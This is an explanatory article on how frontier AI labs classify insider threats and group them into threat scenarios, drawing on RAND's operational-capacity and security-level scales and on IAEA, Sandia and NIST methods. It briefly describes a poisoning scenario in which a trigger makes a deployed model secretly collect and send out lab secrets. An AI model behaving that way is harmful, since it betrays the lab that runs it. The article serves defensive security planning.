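# How insider threats to frontier AI labs are classified and grouped into threat scenarios

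## Who counts as an insider at a frontier AI lab

An insider threat is the possibility that someone an organisation trusts will harm it, on purpose or by mistake, through the access they were given. At a frontier AI lab, a company whose models match or exceed the most advanced available, that access can include model weights, files that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect these files from theft. The experts disagreed widely about how feasible some attacks are, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that labs should put serious effort into reducing it.

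### What a lab has to protect

The files are the model weights, the numbers learned in training, which let anyone who has them run the model. Training takes enormous computing power, a lot of data and considerable engineering skill. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of this, but still needs the model's architecture (its layout before training) and computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). After that, nobody monitors or restricts what the thief does with the model.

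The defender's main advantage against theft is the size of the weights, which run to terabytes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) observes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that nobody can memorise such a file or pass it on in conversation. An insider would have to send it out over the data centre's main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, or some covert channel. An insider might also alter the weights without removing them. SecurityWeek explains that altered, or "poisoned", weights can make a model's output wrong and, in extreme cases, dangerous. Security specialists call an unauthorised change to a model, its training data or its training code an integrity attack.

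The training cluster, the linked machines on which a model learns, saves the model's state at intervals so that a long run can resume after a failure. Each of these saved states, called a checkpoint, is also a portable copy of the model. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), commonly used security standards do not sufficiently cover the systems that hold checkpoints. An insider who copies a late checkpoint may have a model close to the finished one. If an insider corrupts or deletes the checkpoints, the lab has no sound state from which to resume training.

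The architecture takes up far less space than the weights, and RAND notes that an engineer could steal it by memorizing it. The code that implements it is similarly easy to move. Training data are less attractive to a thief, since labs scrape much of them from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators. Alteration of the data is probably the greater worry. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), raises the possibility of an adversary poisoning training data so that a trigger causes the deployed model to collect the lab's research secrets and send them out. An insider who deletes code or data can stop work until the lab restores them.

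An insider can halt or tamper with a training cluster, though not copy it. Its most sensitive part is the management plane, the layer of software and small control processors that administrators use to schedule jobs, update firmware and reach machines remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise there can spread across the whole cluster. A lab also has a reason to hesitate before investigating a halted run, because every hour it spends doing so is an hour of very expensive computing lost.

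Research know-how, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, includes the techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Among language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, such advances halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. The same idea may exist in code, a design document, a slide and several people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas are short. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

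A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. It can then improve every model that person goes on to build. An insider could also delete documents or falsify experimental results, but knowledge scattered across so many places is hard to destroy, and copying remains the main danger.

### Definition by access

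The US government defines insiders by their access. A presidential order established the National Insider Threat Task Force in October 2011 to build a government-wide programme against insider threats. The task force's *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016) defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to an organization's resources", which include personnel, facilities, information, equipment, networks and systems. It defines the insider threat as the risk that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes people who used to have access and people who only have knowledge of the resources.

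Including former employees matters to a lab because a researcher who resigns loses access to the cluster but keeps everything learned there. The Task Force warns that an insider can do as much damage in the 30 to 90 days after leaving as in the time before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as a separate route to know-how, and their experts judged that even the least capable adversaries could use it.

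"Authorised" refers to an insider's access, not to how they use it. For example, an engineer may be allowed to read a design document but not to send it to a rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state that an insider who passes on knowledge they hold legitimately is still acting without authorisation.

Both American definitions describe an insider as a person, but some practitioners now include machine accounts and AI agents. One is Rex Booth, the head of information security at the software company SailPoint, who does so in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). A lab whose coding assistants can read much of its codebase needs a definition that includes them. An insider is then any person or system that can do harm through access the organisation has granted.

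Older definitions of an insider required intent as well as access. Carnegie Mellon University (2006), presenting a study by its CERT security programme and the US Secret Service, limited the term to current or former employees or contractors who acted intentionally. By 2020 the same programme had dropped the requirement of intent. Theis (2020), in *Insider Threat or Insider Risk*, refers to individuals who might use their access "either maliciously or unintentionally" in a way that harms the organisation.

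Britain later made the same change. Until May 2023, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used "insider" only for someone who misused legitimate access to an organisation's assets or intended to. NPSA explained that its research indicated people with legitimate access also cause harm unintentionally, and that a literature review found most definitions were based on access and did not include malice. The old wording also gave the same name to the whole population in which the risk lies and to the few individuals who become a threat, and people used the terms interchangeably.

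NPSA now uses four terms. An insider is anyone with present or past authorised access to, or knowledge of, the organisation's resources. Insider risk is the likelihood and impact of harm from what insiders do or fail to do. An insider threat is an insider, or a group of them, who intends to cause harm or is likely to. An insider event is the act itself. Intent used to be part of the definition of an insider and is now part of the definition of an insider threat.

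The change is also practical, because a lab can list who has access from its own permission records before anything goes wrong, whereas it usually learns of an intention afterwards. The drawback is that the definition covers the entire staff and doesn't indicate which of them to defend against first. Bishop and Gates (2008) complained in *Defining the Insider Threat* that no consistent definition had emerged and that this was holding back research on detection. Official definitions have since converged, at least on access, and the disagreement is now about how to divide up the large group of people who have it.

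### Malicious, careless and compromised insiders

Insiders are most often classified by how they cause harm. A malicious insider acts deliberately, for gain or out of a grievance. The Task Force describes the case of American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company whose software managed the flow of power from wind turbines. The company kept the software on a separate server in Europe and sharply limited access to it, but its largest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, enticed an employee in Austria to steal the source code. Sinovel had accounted for over 70 percent of American Superconductor's revenue, and when it began refusing shipments in March 2011, American Superconductor lost 40 percent of its market value in a day. The employee had hoped for a job and $1.7 million but received $20,000. He was a recruited insider, meaning one who acts for an outside sponsor, and the access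 restrictions didn't stop him because he was authorized to use the server.

A careless insider causes harm without intending to. CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows the rules but ignores them, from accidents, such as mistyping an email address. At a lab, the careless insider might be a researcher who copies a checkpoint to poorly guarded storage to save time, or one who says too much after a conference talk. SecureWorld gives the example of CISA's own acting director, who uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the rules.

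A compromised insider is someone whose account an outsider has taken over, typically after a phishing email tricks the owner into giving up a password or running malicious software. Specialists disagree about how to classify this case. Theis treats it as an unintentional insider threat because the employee let the outsider in by mistake. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, whom SecureWorld also quotes, makes it a separate category. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA published a revised guide on September 9, 2026. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes insider threats in terms of malicious conduct, negligence and unintentional actions, with no separate heading for stolen accounts.

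Haber's arrangement seems more useful for a lab. Training and better tools reduce mistakes, but someone using a stolen password is acting deliberately. That person is an outsider who may know little about the lab's systems. A stronger login procedure could keep them out, but it would still admit a malicious employee.

In practice, the three kinds overlap. An employee who copies files because someone is threatening a relative acts deliberately but unwillingly. The three kinds can also look identical while an incident is under way. When someone is using valid credentials, Booth says, it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" whether the cause is malice, human error or a compromised account. A monitoring system records that an account read a checkpoint at two in the morning, but the reason emerges later, if at all. This uncertainty favours controls that limit what any account can do, whoever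 is using it.

### The people with access

Researchers design and run the experiments and hold most of the know-how. Cluster administrators keep the machines running, data-centre technicians handle the hardware, and security staff manage the logs and permissions that constrain everyone else. Contractors may do any of these jobs. CISA's examples of insiders include vendors, custodians and repair workers.

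Suppliers make it harder to say who counts as an insider, because a lab often relies on people it has never met. If it rents machines from a cloud company, that company's staff can have access to the hardware that stores the weights. Chip and network equipment makers supply firmware, the low-level software built into devices. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that so few companies make AI hardware that buyers have little leverage over them. According to IAPS, weaknesses that are the shared responsibility of several vendors and providers are among the most urgent to fix.

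The number of people who need access depends on the asset. RAND argues that most work with weights does not require reading the whole file, so a lab can let many people use a model while letting very few copy it. Know-how is harder to restrict this way, because engineers have to understand a technique to apply it.

### From an insider to a threat scenario

Suppose a competitor pays a cluster administrator to copy a late checkpoint of an unreleased model. Security analysts would describe this case with four terms.

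An adversary type is a class of possible attackers who share certain attributes. The administrator's type is a recruited insider with administrative rights. Defining the type lets a lab prepare without suspecting any employee by name. An attack vector is one kind of route an adversary can take to get closer to the target. RAND lists 38 vectors for stealing weights, grouped into nine categories. The competitor's approach falls under "bribes and cooperation". If the administrator then looks for a forgotten backup on a weaker server, that is a second vector, the existence of additional, less secure copies. Real operations usually chain several vectors.

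A control is a security measure that prevents, limits or detects what an adversary does. RAND's urgent recommendations include two such controls: keeping every copy of the model weights on a small number of monitored systems, so that none is left in a forgotten backup, and reducing the number of people with access, so that a competitor has fewer people worth bribing.

A threat scenario specifies an adversary, their access, their aim and their target in enough detail to design and test defences against it. For example, an administrator paid by a competitor uses administrative rights to copy a checkpoint from the storage system. A security team can rehearse this scenario to check whether anyone detects the copying.

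The case of the bribed administrator can vary in several ways. The person bribed could be a researcher, or the bribe could come from a foreign state. There could be no bribe at all, only an outsider who has stolen the administrator's password. Or the administrator could copy nothing and quietly alter the training data. RAND's list has no entry for that last case because the study deals only with theft, and a limit on outgoing traffic would not prevent it. Some of these changes call for new defences and others may not. A lab cannot build and test a separate defence for every combination of person, sponsor and aim, so it needs a test for deciding which insiders it can treat as one threat.

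## How analysts reduce a list of adversaries to a few scenarios

Nuclear regulators, electricity companies and government computer departments also face more adversaries than they can plan for separately. Their analysts' methods differ in detail, but together they amount to a procedure with six steps:

1. List the adversary types that might attack.
2. Describe each one by the same fixed set of attributes, such as skill, funding and access.
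3. Drop those that could not do serious harm or would have no reason to.
4. Group the ones that are alike.
5. Choose or construct one adversary to stand for each group.
6. Check that defences built for that adversary also stop the rest of the group.

The most complete method is for nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) shows governments how to turn raw intelligence into a design basis threat, the official description of the adversary that a site must be able to defeat. In *Categorizing Threat* (2007), Duggan, Thomas and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, sort attackers into eight levels so that intelligence agencies could warn electricity companies about a threat without revealing secrets. The US National Institute of Standards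 and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) helps organisations judge the risks to their own computer systems. None of the three deals with AI labs, but a lab could use any of them.

### Listing and describing the adversaries

The IAEA asks governments to combine intelligence, police information, incident reports from site operators and public sources, and to include abilities that attackers could plausibly have but haven't yet shown. Some insiders on the list are adversaries themselves, who either took the job to exploit the access or became hostile later. Others are a resource for an outside group, which can use them through collusion, coercion or deception. A lab could therefore record a bribed administrator as an adversary or as a resource of the competitor who pays the bribe.

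The IAEA then describes each adversary by at least 20 attributes, including motivation, persistence, group size, tools, planning skills, computer skills, knowledge of the target and funding. It accepts that some of this data will be missing. An appendix to the guide contains a blank form for a design basis threat. One row covers the insider who contributes to a cyberattack, with options that include a normal user, an administrator and an outside vendor. A lab could use that row almost unchanged.

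Duggan and colleagues use only seven attributes. Three describe commitment: intensity (how much the adversary will risk), stealth, and the time available for preparation. The other four describe resources: the number of technical personnel, knowledge of computers, knowledge of physical systems, and access. Access means the ability to place a member inside a restricted system, including by blackmailing someone who already works there. They define every grade of each attribute. Intensity, for example, ranges from low, where the adversary will not risk even prison, to high, where the adversary accepts any consequence, including death.

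Duggan and colleagues deliberately left motives and goals out of the seven because they thought existing methods focused on subjective political and social motives and neglected the characteristics that determine which attacks an adversary can carry out. *A Threat Analysis Framework as Applied to Critical Infrastructures* (Duggan and Michalski, 2007) treats discovering intent as a separate task.

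NIST bases the likelihood of an attack on the adversary's capability, intent and targeting, where targeting means how deliberately the adversary has singled out the organisation. Assessors can rate these factors in words, from "very low" to "very high", or in numbered bands, such as 0–15 up to 86–100. NIST's list of threat sources also grades insiders as ordinary, trusted or privileged. At a lab, these might be an office manager, a researcher who can run a model and an administrator who can copy it. NIST warns that experts can produce very different ratings unless each value has a clear definition or good examples, and it recommends recording the reason for each rating.

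### Dropping the irrelevant adversaries

In the IAEA's screening method, the government first decides which consequences are unacceptable and identifies the targets where an attack could cause them. Analysts then consider whether each adversary is capable of causing them, and next whether it has the motive or intention to do so. If a lab is worried about theft of model weights, analysts would probably rule out a caterer who has a door badge but no computer account, because the caterer lacks the capability.

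IAEA says analysts must not exclude an adversary on the grounds that existing security would stop it, because the operator might later remove that security if no listed adversary requires it. For example, a lab might leave its engineers off the list because a permission system prevents them from copying weights. Someone could later relax the permissions to speed up research, without realising that they were the only reason the engineers were left out. IAEA also advises caution before excluding a highly capable adversary only because it appears to lack a motive, since the evidence about motives may be weak. Analysts should record the reason for every exclusion so that they can reverse the exclusion if new information arrives.

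Analysts remove other adversaries from the list because they are too strong. The government sets a capability threshold above which the state is mainly responsible for protection, though the operator may still help. Responsibility for protecting AI labs may be divided in the same way. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes for lessons that could apply to AI developers. One arrangement they outline is a set of government-enforced standards with goals for protection against nation-states. A government that adopted it would have to decide how much of that protection a company can provide by itself.

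### Sorting the rest into groups

After screening, the IAEA has analysts assign each remaining adversary to a type. Attributes define each type, though it may also have a label such as "terrorists" or "criminals". The description of a type should reflect the range of adversaries in it.

Duggan and colleagues fix the groups in advance. Their seven attributes have three or four grades each, which allows 3,888 combinations (five attributes with three grades and two with four). They reduce these to eight profiles, with level 1 the most dangerous:

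| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical personnel | Computer knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
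| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

Analysts assign an adversary that fits no profile exactly to the level it most resembles. Duggan and colleagues made neighbouring levels differ in at least three attributes so that an adversary would not be equally close to both.

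The evidence for the matrix is fairly thin. It is based on professional judgement and open sources, and was tested on a few past attacks. The 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia were placed somewhere in levels 1 to 3, assuming that a single organisation was responsible, which nobody had established. Level 6 was suggested for Joseph Konopka, an American who led a group that vandalised power substations, with the caveat that any mid-level adversary could have carried out the same attacks. Shooting at transmission towers and stealing cable were placed at the lowest levels. None of these cases depended on an employee's access, so they give little reason to trust the matrix for classifying insiders.

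### Typical and composite adversaries

The analyst then chooses one adversary to represent each group. This can be a typical member, whose attributes lie near the middle of the group's range, or a composite that takes the group's worst value for each attribute.

A defence that defeats the composite will also defeat every member of the group, provided that more people, better tools and more time never make an adversary easier to stop. A defence that defeats a typical member may fail against stronger members.

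However, the composite can be expensive. Suppose a site faces a pair of attackers with heavy tools and a team of five with light tools. The composite is a team of five with heavy tools, which matches neither and may not exist. Heavy tools get through the vault door in five minutes and light tools in 20, and the site wants two guards for every intruder. For the pair, four guards must arrive within five minutes. For the team of five, ten guards must arrive within 20 minutes, so six of them can come from a nearby police station. For the composite, all ten must arrive within five minutes, so the site would have to keep six extra guards on duty day and night.

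Planning for a typical adversary works no better here. That adversary might be a group of three who need 12 minutes to get through the door. Six guards arriving within 12 minutes would be too late to stop the pair and too few to stop the team of five. It makes sense to keep two scenarios, since four guards on site and six nearby would stop both groups.

IAEA rejects the simple composite, an adversary that combines the worst characteristics of every threat. In the 2009 edition of its guide, IAEA warned that such an adversary could be unrealistic, that some of its characteristics might be incompatible, and that a site might need unsustainable resources to counter an unrealistically capable adversary. A flow chart in the same edition nevertheless calls the combined characteristics "Composite Threat Characteristics". In the 2021 edition, IAEA requires a combination of attributes that could realistically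 occur together in one adversary.

That rule still needs judgement, since a team of five could buy heavy tools. A lab can sometimes tell from its own records whether a composite adversary is realistic. Suppose one insider on its list can copy checkpoints and another understands the training code well enough to alter it unnoticed. Combining them would be unrealistic at a lab that strictly separates the two jobs, but at a small lab one engineer may do both.

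Composites also depend on every attribute having a worst value. Group size and time have one, but aims may not. For example, neither stealing weights nor corrupting training data is a stronger form of the other. Increasing one attribute can also weaken an adversary in another respect. Duggan and colleagues note that a group that buys expertise or access from outside may become easier to detect. Similarly, five employees plotting together can do more work than one, but there are also more people who might report the plot.

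The IAEA makes two further adjustments to the representative adversary. The first reflects government policy. A government will assume a more capable adversary if it wants a margin for error, and may assume a less capable one after weighing costs against benefits. The second accounts for features of the site, such as its location, design and working practices. The representative threat statement, a simpler document than the design basis threat, omits the site adjustment. Regulators use it to write fixed rules for less dangerous material, whereas an operator who receives a design basis threat designs its own defences and has to show that they work.

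### Checking that the defences stop the rest

A design basis threat describes an adversary but not an attack, so the IAEA has operators turn it into attack scenarios. Each scenario gives a likely route, the time needed to get past each barrier and the probability of detection along the way. Together, the scenarios should cover all credible combinations of the adversary's attributes, as well as collusion between insiders and outsiders.

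The same calculation works for a lab. Suppose a checkpoint takes up two terabytes and the lab limits outgoing traffic to one gigabit per second. Copying the checkpoint out would take nearly four and a half hours, so an alarm that brings a response within an hour would stop a researcher. It might not stop an administrator who can raise the limit or switch off the alarm. If the lab has grouped the two together and chosen the researcher to represent them, this check will reveal the mistake.

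Sandia's levels can't replace the check, because the attributes that increase vary from level to level. Computer knowledge increases from level 2 to level 3, intensity from level 4 to level 5, and both staffing and time from level 6 to level 7. Duggan and colleagues claim only that each level is "in general" more dangerous than the one below it. A lab that can withstand level 2 adversaries may therefore still be vulnerable to the more skilled hackers at level 3.

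### How many scenarios to keep

A lab that uses too few scenarios groups together adversaries that need different defences. A single scenario for all insiders would have to describe either a composite of them, which would be very expensive to defend against, or a typical employee, whose limits don't apply to administrators. If the scenario is theft, the lab may also neglect tampering with the training data. The lab also can't tell which adversary in a group made an expensive control necessary.

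The main problem with having too many scenarios is the work they create. NIST advises against matching threats with vulnerabilities one to one, because there can be a great many of both and a single attack may exploit several weaknesses. Pairing ten adversary types with the 38 attack vectors on RAND's list would produce 380 pairs. IAEA suggests reviewing threat descriptions every 12 to 18 months, and reviewing every pair that often would mean finishing about one each working day. NIST recommends threat scenarios partly to avoid this problem.

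Fine distinctions between scenarios may not mean much either. NIST calls the difference between risks scored 70 and 71 out of 100 relatively insignificant. Two scenarios that differ by so little probably don't justify separate defences. Very specific scenarios also tend to resemble the last incident. Duggan and colleagues complained that defenders were chasing the "threat of the day", and they made their levels broad partly to cover adversaries nobody had identified yet.

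None of the three methods determines the correct number of scenarios. Sandia's matrix has eight levels and IAEA's blank form has two columns, for armed and unarmed adversaries, but governments may write several design basis threats for different sites. To find missing scenarios, NIST recommends repeating the analysis from a second starting point, because an analysis that starts from adversaries can overlook risks that would be obvious to someone starting from the assets.

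### Deciding which adversaries are alike

Analysts have the least guidance on the grouping step. The IAEA tells them to assign each adversary to an "appropriate" type but doesn't say how much adversaries of the same type may differ. NIST lets organisations choose how to treat similar scenarios. Duggan and colleagues refer to the "most similar" profile without defining similarity, although formulas for it exist.

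Suppose an administrator who copies a checkpoint for a competitor would not risk prison, is moderately secretive, has several months to prepare and works alone. Their computer knowledge is medium by Sandia's definition, because a high rating requires the ability to run a research programme. Their physical knowledge is low and their access is high. The closest profile is level 6, which matches on four of the seven attributes. But level 6 has low access, which means the adversary cannot place anyone inside a restricted system. Defences built for that profile would not address the administrator's access, the one attribute that makes them dangerous.

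A small change in the ratings changes the result. If the analyst raises the rating for the administrator's expertise to high, levels 6 and 8 each match on three attributes. If the analyst treats the competitor as the adversary, with a team of engineers, its own research programme and a paid accomplice inside the lab, the same theft could easily belong at around level 4.

Sandia's matrix fits outside groups better than employees. Duggan and colleagues assume that an adversary with only one or a few technical people will not have high knowledge, because such a small group can't train its members or do research. That assumption is reasonable for vandals but not for an employee whose training and access come from the lab. Sandia's security testers had earlier put insiders in a separate category and sorted them by job, such as application designer or network administrator. According to Sandia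 National Laboratories' *Red Team Metrics* (2008), newer models replaced named adversaries with generic levels. These levels represent an insider's position only as a grade of access, one of seven attributes.

Counting all seven attributes equally is itself a judgement about what makes adversaries alike. An analyst who considered access more important would group the administrator with other people who can copy the model weights, whatever their skill or motive. One who cared most about the sponsor would group the administrator with the competitor's hackers, who have no access.

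## The view that adversaries should be ranked by capability

One way to group adversaries is by their resources and skill, regardless of who they are or what they want. Two insiders then belong together if they have about the same people, time, money and expertise behind them. Sandia's eight levels were an early version of this idea. In AI security, it comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which places every attacker on a five-step scale and matches each step with a level of protection.

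### The five operational capacities

RAND calls the steps operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. They classify operations, since the same group of hackers may work hard on one target and barely try on another. Each definition sets a rough upper limit:

| Category | Label | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
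| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access. Insiders have far less of everything except access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
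| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The labels are only examples, and the definition takes precedence if the two conflict. The budget covers one operation and excludes earlier spending, and this exclusion matters most for states. An intelligence agency that has already found a secret way into a popular web browser can reuse it for very little money, so the cost of its attack on a lab would understate its capability.

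RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access, and that it has simplified these into one scale. It defines each category to include the capacities of every category below it, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can. This is true by definition and doesn't depend on evidence about real attackers. A defence that stops one category should therefore also stop all the lower ones, a property that Sandia's levels lack.

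The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on this ranking. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most professional opportunists. The claim is weaker for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Each level includes all the controls of the level before. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and it considered SL5 unachievable when it published the study.

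### How a control gets its security level

RAND started with ways of stealing weights. It collected suggestions from published work and its interviews, and looked for evidence that someone had used each method in a real attack. It included a few methods without such evidence, either because most of the experts who commented thought them likely to emerge or because several experts reported cases that are not public. This produced the list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories.

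The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each operational capacity, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The target is an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to try, given the costs and risks.

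These numbers are less precise than they look. The experts made initial estimates, commented on draft scores and argued about them in workshops, but most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or verbal answers, so RAND describes the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than true averages. Only two of the 32 people interviewed were specialists in insider threats. The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking, but their views on human intelligence, meaning attacks that work by influencing people, varied widely.

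Human intelligence has five vectors, which RAND scored as follows:

| Vector | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisationally approved access | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In the last two, the adversary works through the lab's management. It may use an investment to force the lab to grant access, or pay executives for access.

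A control against a vector belongs in the lowest security level whose matching adversary scores above 1 on that vector.

In candidate placement, an adversary trains someone and helps them get a sensitive job at the target. The method is expensive, but the adversary doesn't have to prepare a person for one particular employer, because many organisations look for similar qualifications. RAND gives the example of Marcus Klingberg, who became deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research and passed information about the country's weapons research to the Soviet Union. OC1, OC2 and OC3 all score 1 on this vector and OC4 scores 3, so controls against planted employees start at SL4. The SL4 measures that seem to address this threat are an advanced insider threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

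Bribery scores 4 at OC3, so controls against it start one level earlier, at SL3, along with the first insider threat programme. A lab that aims for SL3 should therefore prepare for an employee who takes a competitor's money, but not for one trained by a foreign intelligence service before the job interview. Some SL3 controls would hinder both, such as letting staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

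The cut-off at 1 is lenient towards the defender because it treats an attack with up to a 20 percent chance of success as one the lab can ignore, and because the scores refer to a single attempt. If ten groups each make one independent attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the overall likelihood. It also says it didn't apply the rule mechanically, but adjusted the levels through several rounds of consultation to account for how controls interact and the need for backup defences.

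### Applying the scale to research know-how

The scale's first large extension came in July 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied it to algorithmic insights, the research know-how behind AI systems. They kept the five operational capacities unchanged and gave insights their own five levels, called insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which supplement the levels for weights.

The new list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 as inherited from the 2024 list and six as new. The new ones are former employees, elicitation (drawing information out of someone through apparently innocent conversation), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The overlap is smaller than 38, since only about 30 vectors match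 by name. Seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants, for example, were not on the earlier list, and the new list omits password guessing and organisationally approved access.

Most of the additions reflect how small the asset is. Watching a screen through a window is an impractical way to steal a file of several terabytes, but it may be enough to steal a diagram or a few lines of code.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. Three specialised in human intelligence attacks. The participants first filled in worksheets, and eight experts later gave 45-minute interviews. They answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether it could be mitigated, rather than estimating a probability. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They then compared the adversary's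 apparent strength with that of the defences to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

A high score in 2026 may therefore mean something different from a high score in 2024. If 18 of 20 experts call an attack feasible, the attack will presumably score near the top, even if each thinks it would work only one time in three.

### The case for one scale

The simplest argument for the scale is that people outside a lab can understand it. General security frameworks, such as NIST's, have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own requirements. RAND accepts that this helps organisations fit security to their needs, but warns that they can then reach "wildly different conceptions" of what counts as robust security. That may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money. If stolen weights could endanger the public, officials need to be able to compare security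 across labs, and they can do so using five levels with stated adversaries.

A single scale also helps a lab decide what to spend money on first. RAND generally recommends having mature controls for one level before investing in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for every category up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5 (RAND counts eight in its text). They include military takeover, candidate placement and side-channel attacks, in which attackers infer secrets from signals such as a machine's power use or the sounds it makes. A lab that is currently defending against criminals can leave all nine for later. But a lab that must climb several levels within a few years should start early on anything that takes a long time to build.

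Labs can also use the scale to set security targets. Their voluntary safety policies often define the protection a model needs by the attackers it must withstand, and the security levels were designed to fit such policies. Targets can differ by asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an organisation that aims for level 4 security for its weights and level 2 for its research know-how, because it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. An outsider can understand that policy, disagree with it and check whether the lab has carried it out.

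A draft standard for AI data centres from May 2026 already uses the top of the scale, OC5, as the adversary to design against. OC5 covers top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions, with state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The standard's first version focuses on requirements that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing an organisation's own abilities, so that labs could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Some requirements approximate government capabilities and may need government help to meet. This planning depends on a fixed adversary, because a lab can't redesign a finished building whenever its analysts revise their view of who might attack it.

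A deeper reason for putting capability first is that it often determines whether a control works. A hardware limit on outgoing data will stop anyone who can't defeat the hardware, whether they want money or revenge. An analyst who knows only an adversary's motive can't predict whether the limit will hold.

### Insiders in the third category

The argument is persuasive for outside attackers, whose staff, money and expertise tend to grow together, but insiders don't fit this pattern. OC3 covers ten professionals with $1 million and no access to the organisation. It also covers insiders who have far fewer resources and much less expertise but have significant access, such as a senior member of the research team. A disgruntled researcher working in the evenings would belong in OC1 or OC2 if ranked by resources alone.

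RAND says it grouped insiders and criminal groups together because robust defences against them require comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. SL3 therefore includes everything needed against either group. At SL3, a lab has to assume that an attacker may already have unexpected access or abilities, either because the attacker is an employee or because a criminal group has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. In both cases the lab needs a second layer of defence because the outer one has failed. Measures against insiders also help against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account.

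These are good reasons for budgeting for the two threats together. However, they group these two adversaries by the cost of stopping them, while the scale ranks all the others by the resources behind the attack. Two adversaries can cost the same to stop and still need different defences. Very frequent software updates help against a crime syndicate that exploits known flaws, but do little against an administrator who uses the software as intended. A lab that has met half of the SL3 requirements might be protected mainly against the syndicate, and its score would not show this.

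The feasibility scores also hide the difference, because each one represents the most capable member of the category. OC3 scores 4 for finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which is plausible for a team of ten professional hackers but is almost no guide to what a researcher with a grievance could do. Even the 4 for bribery measures an outsider's chance of recruiting an employee. None of the 38 vectors is simply an employee acting alone with the permissions the lab has granted. RAND notes that insider threats "span many of the categories", so a lab would have to judge for itself which attacks on the list each of its employees could carry out.

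The scale also does not distinguish between employees. An administrator who can copy a checkpoint and a technician who can only replace a failed disk are both insiders, so both belong in OC3. The scale therefore does not help a lab decide whose permissions to cut first.

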